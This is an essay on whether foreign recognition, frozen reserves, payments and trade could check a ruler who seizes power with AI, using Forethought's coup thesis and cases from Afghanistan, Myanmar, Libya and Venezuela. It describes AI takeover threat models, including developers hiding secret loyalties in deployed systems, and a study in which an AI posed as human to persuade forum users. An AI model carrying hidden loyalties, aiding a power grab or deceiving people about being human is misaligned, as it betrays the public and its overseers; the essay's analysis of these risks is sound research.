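# Foreign recognition, sanctions and access to money as limits on a ruler who seizes power with AI

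## What a ruler needs from other states

Every dictator so far has depended on other people to stay in power. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them can stall, refuse or change sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence by letting a leader replace all three groups with AI systems that answer only to him. They think the danger extends to established democracies.

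The AI systems that help a ruler seize power would not give him command over anyone outside the country. Foreign governments decide whether to treat him as its lawful ruler, foreign banks decide whether to pay out money that his predecessors deposited, and foreign chipmakers or their governments decide whether he can buy chips. Foreign cooperation means anything a ruler needs that only governments, banks or firms outside the country can grant. If his own subjects can no longer restrain him, how far could foreigners do so by refusing to cooperate?

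### Coups, and what AI would change about them

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually one that already holds some of that power. Davidson describes the two main types in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. In a military coup, senior officers send units to take important buildings, intimidate likely opponents and declare victory over the radio. In a self-coup, or "executive coup" in Davidson's terms, a leader already in office removes the legal limits on their rule, for instance by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists and then changing the law. His example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but by 2020 was authoritarian in most observers' eyes. That coup is hard to date to a single day, so other states had no obvious moment to react.

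Taking the capital can require very few people. Forethought, drawing on the political scientist Erica De Bruin, cites 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. Davidson explains such numbers with Naunihal Singh's theory that no officer wants a bloodbath, so each tries to end up on the winning side. On this theory, a small group can prevail if it makes its victory look settled, which is why plotters seize the radio station.

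Keeping power is harder than seizing it, because the rest of society has to go along while the new ruler turns control of the capital into settled control of the state. This period is called consolidation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one after discontent spread through many parts of society. He adds that with sufficiently powerful AI, those soldiers might have replaced the people who would not cooperate.

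An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a small group in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. Forethought identifies three developments that could make one possible. Leaders could insist on AI systems that are openly loyal to them, as when a head of state uses his authority as commander-in-chief to demand that military robots put his orders first. Developers could hide a loyalty to themselves inside systems that others then deploy. Or a few people could keep for themselves the systems that are best at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. After the coup, AI would also help the ruler consolidate power. Strikes lose their force when AI can do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could in time replace even the allies who helped him.

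All of this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and robots that can do the work of soldiers and labourers. In April 2025, Forethought described these capabilities as far beyond existing systems, but said many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but calls the number "very made up".

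### Other countries in the AI-enabled coups thesis

The thesis is about what happens inside a country, and Forethought writes little about how other countries would respond. It does not consider recognition, sanctions, frozen reserves, blocked payments or lost trade as checks on someone who has seized power. It mostly treats foreign governments as partners in preventing a coup. It would like allied nations to help oversee any centralised AI project, and would give foreign governments access to some AI systems that excel at strategy, so that no small group has sole access to them. It also treats other countries as possible victims, since a coup in the country that leads in AI could let its leaders "effectively seize control over the rest of the world".

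In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan suggests that AI companies could refuse to sell to countries where a coup seems likely. Davidson replies that states may well withhold powerful AI from their adversaries anyway, for national security reasons, and that sellers could also supply versions with guardrails against use in a coup. But he sees refusal as a delaying tactic, because he expects China to develop its own powerful AI and sell it to autocracies. He adds that a dictator in a weaker country might secure power permanently by making a deal with a country like the United States. Some rulers might therefore depend partly on foreign consent to keep power permanently.

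Singh's theory gives another reason to treat foreigners separately. Officers who dislike a new ruler keep quiet because they cannot safely find out who agrees with them, and whoever moves early may end up in prison. A foreign finance minister does not face that risk as long as the ruler cannot threaten her country too. She can object publicly, consult her counterparts abroad and wait a month before deciding. Making the outcome look settled therefore works less well on her than on officers. She may still deal with the ruler because she concludes that he will stay in power.

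### Recognition, money, payments and trade

Four kinds of foreign cooperation matter most:

- Recognition of a government is another state's acceptance that a given group speaks and acts for a country, as distinct from accepting that the country exists.
- State money held abroad consists largely of foreign reserves, the foreign currency, securities and gold that a central bank holds to pay for imports and debts and to support its currency.
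- Cross-border payments usually pass through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for foreign banks and makes payments for them in its own currency.
- Trade brings in goods and technology that the country does not make, and foreign governments can stop some of it through export controls, their limits on selling specified items such as advanced chips abroad.

The things a ruler needs from other states depend on one another. Recognition can determine who may draw on the country's reserves, the reserves pay for imports, and the payment has to reach the seller through a bank.

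Sanctions are restrictions that a state or an international body (the sender) imposes on a country (the target), or on people and firms in it, to punish it or change its conduct. Many foreign refusals to deal with a ruler are not sanctions. A government may put off recognition, a bank may drop customers in a country it considers too risky, and a supplier may decline an order because it doubts it will be paid. These refusals affect the ruler much as sanctions do, but he has no single party with whom to negotiate an end to them.

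### Doing the task, obtaining consent, doing without it

If a new ruler wants an embassy in a country whose government distrusts him, AI could do the embassy's work, such as writing cables, summarising the local press and processing visa applications. It could also help him obtain the host government's consent by working out what its ministers want and how best to put an offer to them. It could even make that consent unnecessary, if he no longer needed whatever the embassy was there to secure. But AI could not make anyone an ambassador, because only the host state can accredit one, that is, accept a named person as the other country's representative.

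The AI-enabled coups thesis is mostly about AI doing work that a ruler would otherwise need people to do. It is persuasive for soldiers and officials because a ruler wants their work done and doesn't have to care who does it. But to get money held by a foreign central bank, he needs that bank to decide to release it, and an AI that could do all of its clerks' work would bring him no closer to that decision.

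The interview offers little evidence that AI could help a ruler obtain other states' consent. Davidson recalls an experiment in which an AI system posted arguments on an internet forum and ranked near the top percentile of human commenters for persuasiveness. Filan, who attributes the work to the University of Zurich, understood that it would go unpublished because the AI had posed as a human, against the forum's rules. Even if the result is accurate, it concerns individuals on a forum devoted to changing people's minds. A foreign ministry has standing interests, lawyers and access to AI of its own, so a ruler would probably need markedly better systems than the ministry's to persuade it. A ruler can also pay for consent or extract it with threats, and AI might give him more means to do either.

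A ruler can sometimes do without other states' consent by making at home what foreigners refuse to sell, or by taking it. Forethought counts hacking among the capabilities most useful for a coup, and a ruler who could steal a chip design would have less need of a licence to buy the chip. But a ruler cannot steal or manufacture recognition, and domestic production cannot make a foreign bank release frozen funds.

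A ruler usually wants foreign recognition and money held abroad for the loans, property and imports they bring. AI seems unable to overturn other states' refusal to recognise him or release the money, but he could live with that refusal if AI supplied enough of these benefits at home.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that foreign refusal can restrain such a ruler has four premises:

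1. The ruler needs things that foreigners control.
2. AI cannot supply them.
3. Foreigners will withhold them.
4. Withholding them hurts the ruler enough, and soon enough, to deter or unseat him.

The conclusion needs all four. Each is also a matter of degree, and may hold in one country and fail in another.

A ruler would need nothing from abroad if the country's own resources covered his armed forces, its food and energy, and the rewards that keep his supporters loyal. AI could reduce his dependence on other states in some ways and increase it in others. Patronage, the money, jobs and privileges that a ruler gives supporters to keep them loyal, can use up a lot of foreign currency, and a ruler who has replaced his supporters with AI and robots has fewer people to pay. The robots may also become cheaper to run. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid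 robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that this could drop below $1 once production scales up. But someone still has to build the robots and the chips inside them. Every country has people it can recruit as soldiers, while very few make advanced chips, so a ruler who automates his army may depend less on his own citizens but more on foreign suppliers.

AI could replace what foreigners refuse to supply if machines could produce adequate substitutes at home, at a cost the ruler will accept, before stocks run out. Forethought's estimate of future AI labour makes this more plausible: by 2030 an AI company could likely afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. These copies would provide labour, but a country cut off from trade may also be short of ore, machine tools or fuel. Much depends on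 how quickly abundant machine labour could make up for such shortages, and on who would own the computers running the copies.

Foreign states will not withhold what a ruler needs if they profit from dealing with him or fear him. Even if most of them do, a single third-party supplier, meaning a state that goes on trading with or aiding a sanctioned regime, may reduce the effect of sanctions considerably. Davidson expects China to play this role by selling AI to autocracies. Foreign governments may also find a self-coup harder to condemn. In the AXRP interview, Davidson grants that a president who deploys a robot army loyal to himself might find legal arguments for doing so, even if they run against the evident purpose of the constitution. He also expects such a president to use no more force than necessary, because it helps him if people still see his leadership as legitimate. A foreign government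 that wanted to keep trading could then tell itself that nothing illegal had happened.

Even a firm and united refusal by other states might not endanger the ruler. Sanctions can make a country poorer, but poverty removes a ruler only if people act on it, such as officers who have gone unpaid, business owners who have lost their markets, or workers who strike. On Forethought's account, these are largely the people AI would allow the ruler to replace. If he has replaced them, the country can suffer badly without much danger to him. Refusal can still put pressure on the machines themselves, by cutting off spare parts, chips or the foreign data centres on which they run. But soldiers can take a capital in a day, while a shortage may take months to have an effect, and by then the ruler may have consolidated power.

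Deterrence affects the earlier decision whether to seize power, and it may be the more promising of the two effects. Forethought argues that many potential coup leaders are opportunists who would seize power only if they had a clear chance, so even modest obstacles could prevent many attempts. The prospect of foreign refusal could be one such obstacle if the would-be ruler expects it, thinks it will last, and minds losing what foreigners would withhold. An AI adviser could help him judge each of these points more accurately, which would help to deter him if other states really meant to hold out but encourage him if they were bluffing.

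## Recognition by other governments

A country remains a state after a coup. Other states usually recognise it when it becomes independent, and according to *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition* (Visoka, 2025), most legal scholars hold that they cannot later withdraw that recognition. Breaking off diplomatic relations does not withdraw recognition. The country therefore keeps its UN membership, treaties, debts and property abroad. Other states have to decide only who may act in its name, which they do by recognising a government.

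Governments do not all mean the same thing by "recognition". According to *Recognition of Governments and the Prohibition of Intervention* (Hasar, 2025), which draws on a review of state practice by the lawyer Stefan Talmon, a state may mean that a group meets the legal criteria for being the government, that the state is willing to have diplomatic relations with the group, or merely that the state supports the group's cause. The word has no standard legal meaning, so others have to infer a state's intention from what it says and does in each case.

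### Effective control and lawful origin

Governments have long disagreed about whom to recognise. One test is effective control, meaning actual command of a country's territory and administration, whether legal or not. The former US president William Howard Taft relied on it in 1923, when he arbitrated a dispute between Great Britain and Costa Rica over the acts of Federico Tinoco, who had taken power in a coup. *The Estrada Doctrine* (Jessup, 1931) quotes Taft's reasoning. He treated other states' refusal to recognise a government as usually a sign that it lacks control of the country, but as weaker evidence if they refuse because of how it came to power.

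The other test is whether a government came to power lawfully. The classic version is the Tobar doctrine, named after Carlos Tobar, a foreign minister of Ecuador. The lecture notes *Recognition PIL* (2023) summarise it as the view that states should recognise only governments that came to power by legitimate democratic means. Central American states adopted a similar rule in treaties of 1907 and 1923. Jessup reported that opinions differed on whether these treaties had discouraged revolutions, though they had plainly not ended them. Such a policy also draws outsiders into constitutional disputes. The US State Department had to decide a contested point in Nicaragua's constitution before it could settle whom to recognise.

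On 27 September 1930 Mexico's foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, rejected the practice of recognising governments. He argued that a state that grants or refuses recognition passes judgment on another country's rulers and so infringes that country's sovereignty. Under the Estrada doctrine, Mexico would say nothing about recognising governments that came to power by coup or revolution, and would keep or withdraw its diplomats as it saw fit. Lawyers usually class this with effective control, because diplomats who stay will normally deal with whoever is in charge. Jessup welcomed the policy but saw that it left some hard decisions. If rebels hold the capital and the old government holds the ports, foreign diplomats still have to choose which side to deal with, and foreign debtors have to choose which side to pay.

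Since then, the law may have come to give more weight to whether a government took power lawfully. *Identifying Governments in International Law* (Pavlopoulos, 2025) says that until the end of the 1980s, a group generally became the government if it controlled the country and was not another state's puppet. Since the early 1990s, control has not been enough if an independent rival has a valid claim under the existing constitution. After the coups in Haiti in 1991 and Honduras in 2009, other states continued to treat the ousted presidents as those countries' leaders, although their opponents held power. If no such rival remains, the earlier rule still applies, so someone who seizes power can become the government by controlling the country.

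Some lawyers doubt that practice has gone even this far. Hasar regards effective control as the rule, with a possible exception where the international community as a whole recognises someone who lacks it. *Introduction to the AJIL Unbound Symposium on Recognition of Governments* (Gathii, 2015) presents Erika de Wet's argument, based mainly on African cases, that customary law does not bar states from recognising governments that took power undemocratically. Six commentators debated her claim.

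*High Stakes and Low Bars* (Landau-Wells, 2018) found that in civil wars, other states generally recognise whoever holds the capital. It traced 61 wars for control of a whole state that began between 1945 and 2014. Rebels took over the government unconstitutionally in 18 cases, and in 16 of these another state recognised them before they had won militarily. The median war went on for 6.8 years after that. In deciding whom to recognise, states seldom put their own economic or geopolitical interests above control of territory. Most of the exceptions were American refusals to recognise communist governments during the Cold War.

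Coups usually begin in the capital. If foreign governments judge them as they tend to judge civil wars, by who holds the capital, a new ruler can meet their standard for recognition almost at once. An obedient robot army would make this easier, because the ruler could hold the capital, and later the rest of the country, against wide popular opposition. Under the test of effective control, it doesn't matter whether people or machines enforce his rule.

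### What recognition gives a government

Recognition allows a government to act abroad in the country's name. Its main legal benefits are:

- **Embassies.** The government can send ambassadors and take possession of the country's embassy buildings.
- **Treaties and contracts.** It can sign agreements that bind the country itself, and not only the people now in charge.
- **Foreign courts.** It can sue in the country's name, and its leader can claim immunity from prosecution. The United States, which did not recognise Nicolás Maduro as president of Venezuela, indicted him and treated him as having no such immunity.
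- **Loans.** The World Bank lends only to the sovereign governments of its member countries.
- **Votes.** The government can name the delegates who speak and vote for the country in international bodies.

Recognition can also decide who controls the country's money abroad. But other states can grant some of these benefits and refuse others, and they can deal with a government they have not recognised. They may accept its ambassador without calling it the lawful government, or meet its officials only to settle a practical matter, such as a border crossing or the return of migrants. Seats in international organisations depend on separate, collective decisions.

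### How the United Nations decides who represents a country

The UN decides who represents a country by reviewing credentials, the documents in which a head of state, head of government or foreign minister names the country's delegates. *Between Idealism and Pragmatism* (Ahlborn 2025) describes the procedure. Governments submit credentials to the Secretary-General every year, if possible at least a week before the General Assembly session opens. The Assembly appoints a Credentials Committee of nine members, which has traditionally included China, Russia and the United States. The committee meets behind closed doors and recommends that the Assembly accept the credentials, reject them or defer a decision. The Assembly then approves the committee's report, with or without a vote. While a decision is pending, the Assembly may seat one side provisionally or leave the seat empty.

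The committee has no detailed criteria for choosing between rivals. In 1950, after two governments had claimed to represent China, an Assembly committee drafted some. The criteria were that a government controlled its territory with the population's acceptance, was willing to carry out the duties of membership, and had been established through the country's own internal processes. The members could not agree on them, and settled for Egypt's proposal to judge each case in light of the UN Charter's purposes and principles and the circumstances.

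A state that votes to accept a delegation's credentials agrees only to work with it inside the UN. *Some Thoughts about Recognition* (Wright, 1950) quotes a UN memorandum from the same year that envisaged a government holding its country's seat while individual members still refused to recognise it. A government can also keep the seat after being ousted, and the General Assembly accepted delegates from the exiled governments of Haiti and Sierra Leone.

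Outright rejection of credentials is rare. In 1974 the Assembly voted 93 to 23, with 14 abstentions, to reject the credentials of South Africa's apartheid government, and the Assembly's president ruled that the South African delegation could not take part in its work. No rival South African government had submitted credentials, and the UN Legal Counsel had advised in 1970 that rejection in such a case would deprive a member of its rights in a way the Charter did not foresee. Ahlborn treats the episode as an outlier.

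### The Taliban: ambassadors without recognition

The Taliban, an Islamist movement, have controlled Afghanistan since retaking it in August 2021, so they are its government under the test of effective control. Only Russia has formally recognised them, in July 2025. Three states, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, recognised them during their first period in power, from 1996 to 2001 (Bisset 2025, *Russia becomes first country to recognize the Taliban government*).

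Yet several governments exchange ambassadors with the Taliban. The news agency IANS (2026), citing the Afghan broadcaster Tolo News, lists China, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan and Russia as having accepted Taliban ambassadors. China, Uzbekistan, the Emirates, Qatar and Belarus have sent ambassadors who presented their credentials in Kabul. Xi Jinping received the Taliban envoy's credentials in January 2024, but China did not intend this as recognition. About a year and a half later, Russia held a similar ceremony in Moscow and announced that it recognised the Taliban government.

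Governments can also negotiate with rulers they do not recognize. In June 2026 a Taliban delegation met EU officials and representatives of 15 member states in Brussels, mainly to discuss returning Afghans who have no right to stay in Europe. Germany deported 31 Afghan men the following month, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The European governments wanted cooperation that only those in control of Afghanistan could provide, so they negotiated with the Taliban while still objecting to recognition.

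The UN has not given Afghanistan's seat to the Taliban. Nasir Ahmad Faiq, the envoy whom the former government appointed, still represents the country, according to the US broadcaster VOA. The Credentials Committee also deferred its decision during the Taliban's first period in power, and the ambassador of the government they had toppled kept the seat until 2001, according to TRT World's *Afghanistan, Myanmar won't be let into UN for now* (2021).

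Non-recognition has cost the Taliban money, although its effect is hard to separate from that of sanctions. Bisset links it to their lack of access to Afghan state funds abroad, including billions of dollars frozen in the United States. Russia's recognition of the Taliban could not release that money, because a state that recognises a government opens only its own courts, embassies and banks to it. Foreign investment has also been scarce. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban builds diplomacy despite lack of recognition* (2026), attributes this to investors' worries about the limited recognition, while Hürriyet Daily News also cites sanctions.

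Non-recognition has not loosened the Taliban's hold on power or changed the policies that Western governments object to most. Girls still have to leave school at 12, and the authorities have kept Afghan women employees out of UN premises since September 2025. A UN source in Kabul told AFP that outsiders' influence depends heavily on the issue, and mentioned progress on narcotics and humanitarian access in some parts of the country.

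The Taliban may have kept their rules partly because formal recognition has become less valuable to them. They already have ambassadors, foreign visits and talks on trade and migration, and they obtained all of this without reopening a single girls' secondary school. Their leaders may also care more about these rules than about anything foreign governments offer in exchange. Withholding recognition can change a ruler's policy only if he wants recognition more than he wants to keep the policy.

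### Myanmar: a seat that the generals cannot fill

The Taliban had defeated their main rivals, but Myanmar's army faced a civil war after it overthrew an elected government on 1 February 2021. The ousted side formed a National Unity Government that claims to be the lawful one. Later in February, the country's UN ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, called in the General Assembly for the "strongest possible action" against the coup. The military dismissed him the next day, but he has kept his seat because the Credentials Committee has deferred its decision on who represents Myanmar each year.

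The UN's credentials committee deferred its decision again in late 2026, when the military-backed government put forward its own candidate. Radio Free Asia's *UN continues to recognise Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar's representative* (2026, in Burmese) reports that the decision moved to the following year, so Kyaw Moe Tun will stay on as ambassador through 2027. China and Russia, which back the military, both sat on the committee. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026) welcomed the outcome as a clear message that the UN will not legitimise the junta. Myanmar's foreign ministry had already dismissed the arrangement as temporary and said it did not amount to recognising the ambassador, according to Arab News' *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026). The ministry is right about the procedure, since a deferral leaves the sitting delegate in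 place without a ruling on either claim, but the generals have still gone more than five years without the seat.

Other international bodies have differed on whether to let the junta represent Myanmar. Some UN agencies left the country's seat empty. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, let the junta appear for Myanmar in a genocide case that Gambia had brought over the army's treatment of the Rohingya minority, so the generals had to defend the country over their own army's conduct. Burma Campaign UK reports that the court found in November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide.

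The military has since sought a legal basis for its rule. Its leader, Min Aung Hlaing, became president in April 2026 after a widely criticised election that an army-backed party dominated. He has visited Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam since then, and nearly half the 11 members of ASEAN, the regional association of states, have increased their dealings with him. ASEAN still excludes Myanmar's leaders from its summits. On 15 November 2026 its members said they "may consider" gradually restoring full representation if Myanmar makes sustained progress on their peace plan, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN seeks 'calibrated engagement' with Myanmar* (2026). Three days later Min Aung Hlaing told parliament that he was reconsidering Myanmar's ties with ASEAN, according to bdnews24's *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026).

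Adhikari and Hodge, in *Advancing "Government Recognition in Uncontested States" as a Research Agenda*, describe most states' approach to Myanmar as deliberately ambiguous. Governments avoid openly recognising any side and keep practical ties with all of them. This denies the generals a clear diplomatic victory, but it also lets other states avoid choosing and lets each side in the country interpret the contacts to suit itself.

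### Libya: recognising rebels before they had won

In 2011, foreign governments used recognition to help remove Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. After protests against him began in February, the opposition in the east formed a National Transitional Council. Italy recognised the council as Libya's government on 4 April, four days after NATO began its air operation and while Gaddafi still held the capital. France, the United States and others did the same over the next three months. Landau-Wells records that recognising countries then transferred billions of dollars in frozen Libyan assets to the rebels while the fighting continued. France and Britain also sent them military aid directly.

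Most states did not recognise Libya's National Transitional Council until the rebels attacked Tripoli, the capital, in August 2011. Thirty did so between 20 August, when the assault was under way, and 31 August, when the rebels declared the city under their control. Russia followed on 1 September and China on 12 September. The UN General Assembly gave the council Libya's seat on 16 September, despite protests from 12 members. The council never gained undisputed control of the whole country.

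Foreign recognition of a rival is more dangerous to a ruler than non-recognition alone. Non-recognition denies him certain benefits, but a recognised rival can also receive the country's money and use it against him. This requires a rival who is able to use it. Libya's National Transitional Council held territory and had fighters and NATO air support. An AI-enabled coup that quickly disarmed all organised opposition might leave foreign governments with nobody to recognise except exiles, who could occupy embassies and make speeches but could not threaten the ruler's hold on the country.

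### Can withholding recognition be unlawful?

The Taliban call the conditions that other states attach to recognition an interference in Afghanistan's internal affairs. International law prohibits intervention, which the International Court of Justice defines as coercion on matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system. The objection is that if whoever controls a country is its government, then a foreign state that refuses to accept that ruler as the government, or recognises someone else, is deciding for the country who governs it.

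Hasar replies that recognition can be a tool of unlawful intervention but is not unlawful in itself. No country has a right to receive another's ambassador or to conclude a treaty with it, so withholding these is not coercion. But a country has a right to its embassy buildings and its property abroad, to immunity from foreign jurisdiction, and to decide whether foreign troops may stay on its soil. States probably break the law if they deny a country these rights because they do not recognise its government.

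Hasar applies the distinction to recent cases. After the military seized power in Niger in July 2023, France rejected the junta's demand that it withdraw its troops and ambassador, arguing that both were there with the consent of the president it still recognised. Hasar thinks this refusal was likely unlawful. In early 2019 more than 50 states recognised the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president. Many European governments accepted his envoys only as his personal representatives, which Hasar considers lawful political support, but the United States and Costa Rica handed over Venezuela's embassy premises to them. He thinks recognition in Libya was arguably unlawful even before any money was transferred, because the recognising states used it to encourage the overthrow of a government.

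On this account, the lawful ways to refuse recognition are mostly mild, and those that would hurt a ruler most are legally doubtful. Hasar acknowledges that this conclusion depends on treating effective control as the test of which government is lawful. If Pavlopoulos is right that a constitutional rival can remain the government without controlling the country, then a state that gives that rival the embassy is dealing with the lawful government and does not deprive the country of anything. A ruler whose only rivals are dead, in prison or willing to serve him would have the stronger legal case under either view.

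### When the ruler already has recognition

A leader who carries out a self-coup already has foreign recognition and does not need to seek it. Jessup observed that when Americans elect a new president, relations with other states continue unbroken. The same continuity protects a president who later removes the limits on his power. His ambassadors are in post, he or his foreign minister signs the credentials for the UN, and nobody submits a competing set. To deprive him of recognition, foreign governments must act against a leader they were dealing with a week earlier.

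Foreign states have seldom denied a sitting leader's claim to office. Neither Pavlopoulos nor Hasar gives a count, but between them they discuss five cases. Foreign states did so during an armed uprising in Libya and after an election in the other four. Most states accepted Alassane Ouattara as president of Côte d'Ivoire in 2011 and Adama Barrow as president-elect of The Gambia in 2016, although the incumbents they had defeated still held power. The other two cases are Venezuela and Belarus. Several European states refused to recognise Alexander Lukashenko as president of Belarus, which Hasar reads as political disapproval with no legal effect.

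In Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia and Venezuela, a rival claimed the office under the constitution. None of the five disputes began when a leader packed the courts or weakened the legislature. Venezuela had been losing its democracy for years, but Guaidó's supporters abroad acted only after Maduro had been sworn in for another term following controversial elections. Maduro remained in power, and states disagreed about who was president until 2023.

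The UN could in principle reject the credentials of a leader who has no rival, but it would have to follow the South African precedent and go against its own Legal Counsel's earlier advice. The stronger position of constitutional claimants does not help much here either, because a leader who has filled the highest court with loyalists can obtain a ruling that his measures are constitutional. Any government that wants to keep dealing with him can cite that ruling, while governments that disagree would have to contradict the country's own judges about its constitution. In the dispute over Venezuela, both camps said that the constitution supported their position.

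The president Davidson imagines, who has a loyal robot army and a legal case for it, would give foreign governments even less to react to. He might not have lost an election, and there might be no rival president abroad to recognise instead. The precedents suggest that most states would keep recognising him. Outside Libya's civil war, governments have reacted most strongly when a leader lost a vote and refused to leave, so a leader who cared about recognition would have good reason to secure control well before the next election.

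## Reserves held abroad and cross-border payments

After a self-coup, a president usually keeps control of the country's bank accounts abroad. The central bank's staff can send the same instructions as before, and foreign banks have no reason to question them. Someone who takes the capital city by force has to get those banks to accept new signatures. Either ruler can lose the money if the country where it is held orders a freeze.

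### Where reserves are and who can sign for them

Most reserves are entries in another institution's records. A central bank holds its dollars as a balance at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York or a commercial bank, and its bonds as records at a securities depository such as Euroclear in Brussels. A country can keep gold in its own vault, but many central banks leave part of theirs in London or New York, where they can sell it or borrow against it quickly. These arrangements make reserves easy to spend, but the host state can also easily block them.

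To move reserves held abroad, authorised staff at the central bank normally send an authenticated instruction to the custodian, the institution that holds the assets, which carries it out. AI might help someone fake such an instruction, but thieves have done so without it. In 2016 they sent the New York Fed forged orders to move $951 million belonging to Bangladesh's central bank. Most of the transfers failed, but about $81 million reached the Philippines. Forgery works only while the custodian suspects nothing, so it is of little use to a ruler whose coup is publicly known.

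When two people claim to speak for one central bank, the custodian may pay the wrong one and then owe the money again to the other. Congress dealt with this problem in April 1941, when Germany had overrun much of Europe. Under the rule in the Federal Reserve's *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits*, a custodian is safe if three conditions hold:

1. A Federal Reserve bank holds property in the name of a foreign state that the United States recognises, or of that state's central bank.
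2. The state's accredited representative in the United States, normally its ambassador, tells the Secretary of State who may control the property.
3. The Secretary accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the bank.

Under section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act, a foreign state's accredited representative in the United States can name a person to control the state's money at a Federal Reserve Bank, and the Secretary of State can certify that person's authority to the bank. If the bank then pays on that person's order, the law conclusively presumes that the payment was lawful, and nobody can make the bank pay twice. The same protection covers commercial banks with federal deposit insurance. A bank may pay without a certificate, but it carries the risk if the claimant's authority is disputed. An ambassador who stays loyal to an ousted government can therefore be a serious obstacle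 to a new ruler. In January 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the rule to give Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, authority over certain Venezuelan accounts at the New York Fed and other American banks.

The US president can also freeze a foreign state's assets under emergency powers, after which nobody may move them without a Treasury licence. Under section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act, the Secretary of State must wait for notice that any necessary licence has been or will be issued before certifying who may sign for the account. A ruler may therefore need both the State Department's certification and a Treasury licence to use the reserves. The country still owns its frozen assets, and confiscating them would be a much larger legal step because central bank property is generally immune from seizure.

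### Myanmar's attempted withdrawal

On 4 February 2021, three days after their coup, Myanmar's generals, acting in the name of the country's central bank, tried to move about $1 billion out of the New York Fed, Reuters reported the following month. The Fed's safeguards initially blocked the transfer. Myanmar was already on an international money-laundering watch list, so its transactions received extra checks. US officials then delayed approval until President Joe Biden signed an order on 10 February that gave them legal authority to block the money indefinitely.

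Officials only had to hold up the generals' request for six days, and they could do that without first deciding who governed Myanmar. Few foreign responses can move faster than a coup, and this one depended on the money still being in New York when the generals asked for it. The $1 billion was a minority of Myanmar's reserves, and the army went on to fight a long civil war without it. The Federal Reserve does not publish individual countries' balances, so public figures do not show whether the whole sum was still blocked in late 2026.

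### Afghanistan's funds in New York

Afghanistan's central bank had put most of its money into US Treasury bonds and European central banks. After the Taliban takeover, foreign governments froze more than $9.4 billion in assets, about 90 per cent of the country's reserves, according to the Russian state news agency Prime (2026). About $7 billion of this was in New York.

In February 2022 President Biden split the Afghan central bank's reserves in New York. He set aside half, $3.5 billion, for the benefit of the Afghan people, and that September it went to the Afghan Fund, a new foundation in Switzerland. The other half stayed in New York because victims of the September 11 attacks and their relatives were suing for it. They hold court judgments against the Taliban and others for far more than $3.5 billion.

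 Ariana News' *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims* (2026) puts the total at nearly $17 billion.

A federal judge refused the families the money in 2023, partly because using it to pay the Taliban's debts would treat the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, a decision that belongs to the president. An appeals court also ruled against the families. In October 2026 the attorneys general of 30 states asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, Ariana News reported. Non-recognition has kept the money from the Taliban and, so far, from their creditors.

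The half held in Switzerland has not gone back to Afghanistan's central bank either. In *Do Afghan lives matter?* (April 2026), Norah Niland still urged the Afghan Fund to recapitalise the bank. On 25 November the Taliban's economy minister again asked the UN mission in Kabul to help release the reserves, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan's frozen reserves* (2026).

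The freeze hit ordinary depositors first, as Afghan banks ran short of cash in 2021 and strictly limited withdrawals. By March 2026 private deposits had climbed from less than $1 billion to nearly $3 billion, according to Afghan bankers' association figures reported by Prime. Both the association and the agency have reasons to present the recovery favourably, but the banking system evidently survived. Aid helped, as the UN flew in about $2.9 billion in banknotes between the Taliban takeover and early 2024. Much of that money ended up supporting the Afghan currency while the government could not use its own reserves.

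### Venezuela's gold in London

In 2018, the Bank of England declined to release part of Venezuela's gold, citing anti-money-laundering requirements, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). Britain recognised Guaidó as interim president only in February 2019. As in Myanmar's case, the custodian withheld the assets before the political decision that later justified withholding them.

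Two boards then claimed to run Venezuela's central bank, one appointed by Nicolás Maduro and the other by Guaidó. They fought in London over the gold, then worth about $1.95 billion, and over about $120 million from a gold swap between the central bank and Deutsche Bank. Under the "one voice" principle, explained in the UK Supreme Court's press summary of the *"Maduro Board"* case (2021), British courts accept the government's statement of who is president as conclusive. Britain had recognised Guaidó, so English courts could not treat Maduro as president for any purpose.

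Maduro's board also relied on rulings by Venezuela's highest court, which had declared Guaidó's appointments void. The UK Supreme Court sent the question of whether to recognise those rulings back to a lower court, but held that English courts could not give effect to them if they rested on the view that Guaidó was not president. The lower court rejected them in 2022. A ruler therefore cannot use rulings from loyal judges to get reserves held in Britain if the British government has recognised someone else.

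Guaidó's interim government dissolved at the start of 2023, and the gold stayed where it was. US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Two days after the capture, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper told the House of Commons that Britain still did not recognise the Venezuelan government and wanted to keep up pressure for a transition to democracy (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 5th January 2026*, 2026).

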